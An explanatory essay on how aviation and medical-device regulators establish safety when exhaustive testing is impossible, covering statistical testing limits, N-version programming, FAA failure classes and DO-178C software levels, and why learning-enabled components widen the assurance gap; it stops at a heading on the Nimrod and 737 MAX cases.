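# Establishing safety when exhaustive testing is impossible: aviation, medical devices and learning-enabled autonomous systems

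## Why testing alone cannot show that a system is safe

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that shows whether a system is safe enough to use. It covers aircraft, medical devices, weapons, nuclear plants and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. In most of these fields, an authority must approve a design before anyone may operate or sell it. Tests can provide only some of the evidence for that decision, because an aircraft or an infusion pump (a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein) will meet far more situations in its life than any laboratory can stage.

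Regulators still approve aircraft and medical pumps. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit research organization, cites flight safety and medical devices as precedents for military machines that choose their own actions. Test results only partly supported the claims of safety in those older fields, so how good the precedent is depends on what else supported them.

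### Hazards, levels and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft flying too slowly to stay up or a pump with air in its line. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that the requirements and the system suit the intended use. A braking program that meets its specification passes verification, but it should fail validation if the specification doesn't account for ice.

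Industries give each component an assurance level, based on how bad its failure would be, which determines how much checking it must receive. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, are checked more thoroughly than its reading lights. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists several of these schemes alongside approximate tolerable failure rates. Aviation software runs from level A, which Lohn pairs with one failure in a billion hours, down through level D, at one in a thousand hours, to level E. The car industry orders the letters the other way, so D is the strictest level. Lohn warns against reading the levels simply as failure rates. DO-178C, the main guidance document for airliner software, similarly warns that the calculations used for random hardware failures do not suit software errors.

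A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, a hypothetical safety case addressing overheating in an incubator for newborn babies might have the top claim that the air inside will not exceed 39 °C in a ward no warmer than 30 °C. The argument is that the incubator can overheat only if the temperature controller leaves the heater on and a separate thermal cut-out also fails to break the circuit. The two share no sensor, software or power supply. Each step is a smaller claim with its own evidence. A wiring diagram and an inspection report support the separation, trip records from several hundred cut-outs support the reliability of the cut-out, and a fault analysis covers the controller.

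A reviewer's job is to challenge the steps that connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose a blanket can fall across the air duct and keep warm air away from both sensors. One cause then defeats both protections, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the top claim is left unsupported even though every document in the file is accurate. The test records in this safety case support only a modest claim about a simple part. Using test records to support the top claim for a complicated system is difficult because of the amount of testing required.

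### Too many cases

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input, state and sequence it could encounter. A routine that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Unlike that routine, control software usually has memory, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Even a controller with only ten possible inputs, read ten times a second, could receive 10⁶⁰⁰ different sequences of inputs in one minute.

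In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. He calculated that testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He also pointed out that the circuit would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, but users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for.

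At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969, Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Alan Perlis, an American computer scientist, disagreed. He thought that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that a number of properly studied test cases would be enough. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to Dijkstra's claim. If the set of inputs is finite and small enough, one can try them all, and the result is a proof. This is possible for a function of one 8-bit number, which has 256 cases, but flight control software has too many possible inputs to try them all.

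When software passes a test, that is weak evidence that it will handle a similar untested case correctly. Bridge engineers cannot test every possible load either, but they can infer more from the tests they do run. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five, because it responds smoothly to load and load is what breaks it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the same reasoning does not work for software. Digital systems jump from one output to another without passing through intermediate values, and they fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress.

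### Too few hours

Engineers can still run the system under a sample of realistic conditions, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in service. The difficulty is the time this takes.

Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). After a clean run of n hours, the tester asks how large λ could be before such a clean record becomes implausible, and conventionally draws the line at a probability of 5%:

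e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a test that runs for n hours without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n failures per hour. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Aviation authorities set a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours for catastrophic failures, and supporting it at 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. The table applies the rule to the rates that Lohn pairs with the aviation levels.

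| Target rate per hour | Aviation level | Failure-free hours needed | On one copy | On 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the test inputs resemble those in service, someone notices every failure, and the software stays the same throughout. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence through testing is to run the program for a long time again.

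A target as strict as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is reasonable. According to the same paper, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one-in-ten chance that a given critical system fails catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible ways around this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a slightly stricter target, a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, a tester should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years.

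Running tests faster than real time could shorten the testing, and Butler and Finelli accept that this works for a system that receives very few inputs. If one input arrives each month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and designers tend to use all the computing power they have, which leaves little room to speed up the tests.

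Another approach is to fit a curve to a program's improvement as bugs are removed and project it forward. This is called reliability growth modelling. Removing six bugs from one experimental program reduced its chance of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. Butler and Finelli projected the curve and found that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The curve flattens because testing reveals large faults early, while small ones stay hidden. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

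Redundancy is the most attractive way around the limits of testing. Three teams write the same program separately, all three versions run, and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, the probability of failure in an hour is roughly 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. The 10⁻⁸ figure therefore depends on an assumption that no feasible test can check. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts, and a century of testing would still most likely show none. The assumption did badly in experiments with less reliable programs, where joint failures could be observed. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program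 written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together often enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion, t₀ hours of testing without failure give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the system will survive a further t hours. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe that figure before the test begins. At very low failure rates, nearly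 all of the confidence has to come from a source other than the test, and the argument should be about whether that source justifies it.

This result is narrower than is often assumed. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For example, an emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong. If its target is one failure in 10,000 demands, the rule of three requires 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a feasible test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit that they never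 proposed. The reliability that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

They also acknowledged that cheap computing now allows very long simulated tests. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct. If the simulator omits weather that could cause a crash, even a billion simulated hours are weak evidence that the aircraft is safe.

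Standards bodies have not fully settled whether testing is enough either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lists statistical testing as "highly recommended" for validating software at the highest level, although another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

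### What fills the gap

Dijkstra's answer was to reason from a product's internal structure. Nobody can establish by sampling that a multiplier is correct, but an engineer who knows how it is built can reason about each stage and then about the combination. Mathematical proof is the strict form of this reasoning and can cover every input at once. But a proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so if the description omits ice, the proof does not show that the product is safe in ice. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

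Controlled development provides evidence about how people made the system, such as whether they wrote the requirements down, traced each piece of code to one of them, and had someone else review the work. It is sensible practice, but only weak proof that the product is reliable enough. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n of its past uses. Starting from no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next use will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will miss its target. Few methods have even ten measured successes. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that his authority had certified the Airbus A320 but could not establish some things about its software "to a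 fully verifiable level".

A system's architecture can reduce the reliability that a difficult component needs. Because the incubator has a simple, separate cut-out, its controller does not need to be exceptionally reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, UK nuclear guidance applied the same principle by not crediting safety-critical software with anything better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so designers had to achieve the remaining safety by other means. A single cause can still disable both a component and its protection, so the reliability figures depend on how well the two are separated.

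Sample trials test the finished product with real patients, with real pilots or on real roads. They catch mistakes in the requirements, which verification cannot do, but the rule of three limits them like any other test. A trial with 300 patients and no serious injuries is compatible with a rate of one injury in a hundred.

Monitoring a system in use continues the trial after approval, on a larger scale than any manufacturer could afford. Even so, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and passengers would be exposed to any undiscovered faults during that time. A long good record can also end abruptly. The telephone switches of the US Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

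Approval normally rests on several of these kinds of evidence at once. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining them helps, but not dramatically. A good development process justifies somewhat more confidence at the start, and a test without failures adds somewhat more, but the total still falls short of the target, often by several orders of magnitude. They criticised the aviation authorities of the day for requiring a very low failure probability in airliners and, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Defenders of the rules have cited the same mathematics to argue that certifying without numbers is correct because proof by numbers is impossible. Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics alone, but it does show that approval relies on judgement where the evidence falls short. A safety case at least records that judgement so that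 others can challenge it.

### Why learned components widen the gap

A learning-enabled system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from written rules, typically a neural network that, for example, finds pedestrians in camera images. Such a component can have far more possible inputs than conventional software. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, compared with 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers. Exhaustive testing was already impossible for the smaller number, so the increase changes little. The more serious problem is that learned components weaken the other kinds of evidence.

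Verification needs a requirement to check against. For a multiplier, the requirement is complete because arithmetic determines the right answer for every pair of numbers. Nobody can write an equivalent definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so engineers train a network on examples that people have labelled, and use those labels in place of a requirement. The network can match every label and still be wrong about a person pushing a bicycle at night, and engineers have no written definition that would reveal the error.

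Inspecting the software also helps less when a component is learned. Lohn observes that with ordinary automatic braking software, a designer decides how the car will respond to its sensors and writes the decision into code, which a colleague can read. With a learned component, the decision comes during use, after the review is over. Sparrow and colleagues judge it generally impossible to follow such software line by line. They also doubt that sampling can make up for this, because testers are unlikely to know how often each kind of situation will occur in service. The rule of three assumes that the test draws on the same mixture of situations as real operation. Developers normally test a network on examples set aside from the same collection that trained it, so a test without failures is only indirect evidence of how the network will perform on the road.

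A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. Lohn calculates that it must classify 99.999997% of images correctly to keep errors down to one in a thousand hours, the least demanding rate in aviation. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in a hundred images. That comparison is dated, and it is also rather harsh, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame has another chance to detect them a tenth of a second later. How much the second frame helps depends on whether its errors are independent of those in the first, as it did with the three programming teams. They probably are not, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

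The problem also arises across a fleet. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, and possibly at the same moment, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. They propose building an assurance argument from all the available evidence, including evidence about what happens inside the machine between perceiving a scene and choosing an action. In 2018 they listed instruments for observing this process among the open challenges.

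## How airliner software is approved

On an aircraft with electronic flight control, the pilot's stick sends a signal to computers, which calculate how far the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down) should move and command hydraulic actuators to move them. Because no cable or rod connects the stick to the tail, the pilots may have no other way to control the aircraft if the computers stop or send a wrong command. The manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that such a failure will practically never happen, even though nobody can test the computers' program exhaustively.

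In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Section 25.1309 of its rules for large aircraft sets a general safety requirement for onboard systems. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to meet it, but manufacturers may propose others. The circular replaced a 1988 version and aligned the American severity classes with the European ones.

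### Classing the failures

The work starts early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers work out how each function could fail and classify the results, which the FAA calls failure conditions, by their effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. Elevators that stop responding, or that move to full deflection without a command, would probably destroy the aircraft. If the computers stop limiting steep manoeuvres but still respond to the stick, the pilots lose a safety margin and have to work harder. Losing one of three computers, with a message to the crew, hardly affects the flight.

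The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
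| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times in the life of the whole aircraft type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the whole type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Because the limit is "about" 10⁻⁹, the FAA may accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition. Data on component failures are rarely precise enough to distinguish the two figures. For minor conditions, the FAA asks for no calculation.

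The class also depends on what the pilots can do about the failure. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error, so analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. This assumption proved wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

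That limit applied to all the systems together. To check it, somebody would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The training company Sassofia (2024) calls the assumption of a hundred conditions arbitrary in its account of the matching European rules. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each exactly at its limit, would exceed the overall target by a factor of three.

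So 10⁻⁹ is a share of a risk budget based on 1960s accident rates. The FAA does not use it as a goal for the accident rate, and has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not qualify a failure as "extremely improbable", the term in the rule, if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible faults.

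### Three channels and one shared cause

Because of the single-failure rule, flight control computers come in sets. Suppose an aircraft has three channels, any one of which can fly it, and each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Engineers work out the combined risk with a fault tree, which has the failure condition at the top and the component failures that could cause it below. Here the top is "all three channels lost". An AND gate joins it to the three channel failures, because all of them must happen. If they are independent, the probability for a one-hour flight is

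10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²,

which beats the target by a factor of a thousand.

Now suppose that one channel failure in a hundred comes from something that takes out all three, such as a water leak above the rack that holds them. The tree then needs an OR gate at the top, because either the leak or three separate failures will do:

(0.99 × 10⁻⁴)³ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a million times worse than the first answer and a thousand times over the target. A fourth channel would shrink only the first term, which is already negligible. To meet the 10⁻⁹ target, the designers would have to ensure that no more than one channel failure in 100,000 has a shared cause. By the rule of three, showing this from records would require about 300,000 channel failures, none with a shared cause. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, collecting them would take 3 billion hours, the same impractical figure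 as for testing a single system against a target of 10⁻⁹.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes by inspection. They go through the aircraft zone by zone to see what sits next to what. For each outside event, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, they trace everything it could damage. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that all the channels might share. Under the FAA guidance, failures that nobody can show to be independent count as a single failure, so the leak would rule out the design before any calculation.

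Hidden failures can also invalidate the calculation. If one channel can fail unnoticed until a mechanic checks it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed before a given flight may be as high as 0.1. The chance of losing all three channels then rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, which is the whole allowance. The FAA wants designers to make such failures detectable when they occur. Where they can't, one accepted approach is to check often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than one in a thousand, which in this case means every ten hours.

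Manufacturers take most of these methods from two documents by SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4761 explains the analyses, and ARP4754 sets out the development process that includes them. SAE issued the current editions, ARP4761A and ARP4754B, in 2023.

### Programs that fail together

These calculations work for parts that break. If all three channels run the same program, a mistake in it can stop all three at once, so the fraction of failures they share is 100% rather than 1%. The obvious remedy is N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs.

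The idea came from hardware, where duplication works well because wear affects each unit separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) cautions that this does not necessarily hold for software, whose faults are design faults. Five years earlier, Knight and Leveson had used 27 versions of one program to test whether versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that programmers working separately would still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

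The versions came from students at two American universities, all working from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases, and in each case compared 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

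Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on some cases, as many as eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been less than one chance in 5,000 of eight failing together on any of the million cases, even if each program had failed on 1% of them, which is worse than any did. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may explain why their programs failed on the same cases.

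Most of these programmers had only a few months of work experience, and they all worked on one small problem that involved a lot of geometry. Knight and Leveson therefore limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment tested only whether failures were independent. A vote among three programs can still be much more reliable than one program, but nobody can calculate how much more by multiplying the three failure rates together. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the arguments for independence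 were too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

Some aircraft do run different programs side by side, with the more modest aim of switching a function off when the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, according to Knight and Leveson, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. This protects against any mistake the two programs do not share, provided the aircraft can manage without the function.

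The cost of writing every program several times limited the technique to a few safety-critical fields. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. It is no safer to assume that these versions fail independently, and several versions from one model could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

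### A level instead of a rate

Engineers can estimate a processor's failure rate from the record of random failures among thousands of processors of the same type. Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The frequency of those conditions could be treated as a failure rate, but testing cannot establish that it is very low. The FAA calls a part that stops working a failure, and a mistake in requirements, design or code an error, which may cause failures but is not itself one.

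For errors, the FAA accepts a different kind of evidence called development assurance, which is planned work to establish with adequate confidence that the errors have been found and corrected. Under the circular, exhaustive tests and direct inspection may still suit simple systems. The FAA accepts development assurance for complex ones because they would need too many tests or because nobody can determine all their states. The more severe the possible failure, the more of this work developers must do. The fault tree for the flight control computers therefore has probabilities for processors and power supplies, while the software is assigned a level from A to E. A probability of 10⁻⁹ calculated from the tree covers only the hardware and assumes that the software is correct.

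Under ARP4754, engineers first assign a level to each function and then to the hardware and software that carry it out. Total loss of pitch control is catastrophic, so the function gets level A, and a single program responsible for all of it gets level A too. Sometimes the system can be designed so that a complex program needs only a lower level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a simple level A monitor checks a complex level C program and cuts off bad output. This suits functions that an aircraft can do without for a while. It does not suit a program that alone controls the elevators, because switching that program off would itself be catastrophic.

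### What DO-178C asks for

For the program itself, the manufacturer follows DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart. The first edition dates from 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite published in 1992, tied the levels to the worst effect that software could have on an aircraft. DO-178C updated that text in 2011 and is still the current edition, though *DO-178C Certification*, a guide from the testing-tool vendor TASKING, notes that older projects may stay with DO-178B.

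The applicant must show that the software meets the DO-178C objectives for its level. Some of these objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work checks it.

| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
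| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The step from D to C is by far the largest. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, examines each level in turn. At level D, the developers must show that the software's high-level requirements follow from the requirements for the whole system, and that the finished program meets them, handles abnormal inputs and works on the computer it will fly on. They must also keep strict control of versions and problem reports, but nobody has to read the code.

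From level C upwards, developers must also write out the steps between the requirements and the code. For example, an aircraft requirement might be that the pilot cannot overstress the wings. A high-level software requirement would then be to limit the pitch command so that the load stays below 2.5 times the force of gravity. A low-level requirement would give the formula, the permitted range of each input and the response to a missing sensor, in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from it.

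Trace data link each of these steps to the next, and link the tests to the requirements they check. A reviewer can start from the wing and follow the links to specific lines of code and test results, which shows whether anyone forgot a requirement. A reviewer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Code without a requirement may do something that nobody has assessed. Developers sometimes need a requirement that doesn't follow from a higher-level one, such as how often a program must reset its timer. They must report any such requirement to the system safety engineers, who check that it creates no new hazard. This tracing fails for a neural network, because its weights come from training and no requirement explains any individual weight.

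Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern whether the high-level requirements, low-level requirements and software architecture suit the computer, three concern whether the low-level requirements, architecture and code are verifiable, and one concerns coverage. Level B also requires independence for 13 more objectives, which is the larger change. Level C requires it only for the checks by quality assurance staff, but at level B somebody other than the author must also confirm, for example, that the code meets its low-level requirements and that the algorithms are accurate. This should help with slips and wishful thinking, but it will help less with the kind of mistake that Knight and Leveson found, which several competent people make because the problem itself is misleading.

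Level A adds only two more objectives. One concerns machine code from the compiler that has no counterpart in the source. The other is the strictest form of coverage.

### Four tests instead of eight

Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Take the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels. A simplified rule might be to raise them if the left wheels are on the ground (A) or the right wheels are on the ground (B), and the pilot has armed the system (C):

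(A or B) and C.

Three conditions, each true or false, make eight combinations. Statement coverage, the level C criterion, needs only one test that raises the spoilers, because that test runs every line. Decision coverage, for level B, needs one test where the spoilers rise and one where they don't, such as all three conditions true and all three false. The program would still pass those two tests if the programmer had written "A and B and C" by mistake, or put the brackets in the wrong place and written "A or (B and C)".

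Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For every condition, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: armed | Raise spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 3 | False | False | True | No |
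| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. Test 1 catches the mistake of writing "A and B and C". Test 4 catches the misplaced brackets, which would make the spoilers rise as soon as the left wheels touched, even if they were not armed. In general, n conditions need about n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so a decision with 20 conditions needs about 21 tests instead of more than a million.

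Running four tests instead of all eight can miss errors. If the programmer had written "exactly one of A and B, and C", the program would pass all four tests but leave the spoilers down whenever both sets of wheels were on the ground, as they are on every normal landing. To catch such errors, DO-178C has engineers write their tests from the requirements, which would lead them to try a normal landing, and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests still haven't exercised some condition, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code serves no purpose. But no coverage measure can find a condition that is missing from the rule. If the spoilers should also wait until the engines are at idle and the rule omits this, all eight combinations of A, B and C will still pass.

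### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, sets out when mathematical proof can replace reviews of the requirements, design and code, and some of the tests that show the program meets its requirements. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and developers must justify every assumption. Where proofs replace tests, developers can't measure test coverage, so they must show instead that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code has no unused parts or unintended flows of data. They must still run the program on the real computer, because a proof about code does not cover the electronics.

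Suppose a routine should never command more than 20 degrees of elevator. If the input is above 20, the routine outputs 20. Otherwise, it outputs the input unchanged, which is already within the limit. These two cases prove that the limit holds for all of the roughly 4 billion values of a 32-bit input.

The usual computer format for decimal numbers, however, includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is above 20 comes out false, so the routine would pass it straight to the elevators. Trying to prove the routine correct will reveal this fault only if the proof uses the computer's number format rather than ordinary numbers.

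### Whether the objectives deliver the rate

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has shown how completed objectives translate into a failure rate. The probability limit for catastrophic failures is a hundred times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones, but level A, the corresponding software level, adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks to level B. Those additions are unlikely to make software a hundred times more reliable, and DO-178C offers no calculation to suggest that they do. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, conceded that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. John Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, said in a talk that "we don't really know why DO-178B worked".

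Rushby's remark assumes that it did work, and the objection is usually answered by citing the service record. Holloway noted in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that by 2012 DO-178B had been the main route to approval for about two decades, and that aviation software has a good safety record. This is better evidence than most industries have. But the record reflects many different programs, as well as the pilots, backup systems and mechanics who dealt with their faults. There is also no comparison group, because airlines do not fly critical software that skipped the process. The record therefore supports continuing with the whole arrangement, but it cannot show which of the 71 objectives matter or what would happen with a fundamentally different kind of software. Rushby reached the same conclusion, and thought the effect of new conditions, such as more autonomous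 aircraft, was hard to predict.

Holloway's other reply was to look for the argument implicit in DO-178C, that meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. From 2012, he and his colleagues at NASA tried to write out that argument as a full safety case. Holloway and Graydon kept to the standard's wording, avoided guessing at reasons, and finished the reconstruction before judging it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions.

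Engineers outside the software team decide what the software must do for the aircraft to be safe. If those requirements are sufficient and the program meets them, the program is safe. DO-178C can therefore deal almost entirely with correctness, although correctness and safety are not the same in general. A second argument, based on planning, reviews, version control and coverage, gives reasons for confidence that the first argument has been carried through properly. All the differences between level A and level B are in this second argument.

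This is a coherent answer to the charge that DO-178C is only paperwork, but it does not address the objection about rates. At most steps, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why the evidence was enough and had to add wording close to "these objectives are sufficient for level D". They report that the committee behind DO-178C largely agreed on which objectives to include but not on why, and even less on why an objective belonged to one level rather than another. According to Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway also examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all could give implausible results, even on slightly altered versions of their inventors' own examples.

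The missing reasons matter most when somebody wants to replace one kind of evidence with another. Without a record of what tracing and coverage were supposed to establish, nobody can say what a learned component would have to provide instead. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for such components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance.

The reconstruction also shows how much DO-178C leaves to the people who write the system requirements and assign the levels. Rushby noted that several incidents had come from faulty software requirements, and a program that perfectly meets a faulty requirement will pass every check. Similarly, if the safety assessment rates a failure as minor when it can bring down the aircraft, the developers will comply with the standard by completing 26 objectives instead of 71, and no one will be required to read the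 code.

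## Two aircraft whose safety assessment was wrong

Official inquiries found that engineers had underestimated a fatal hazard in two aircraft: the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the FAA had approved the 737 MAX.

### Fuel next to a hot pipe

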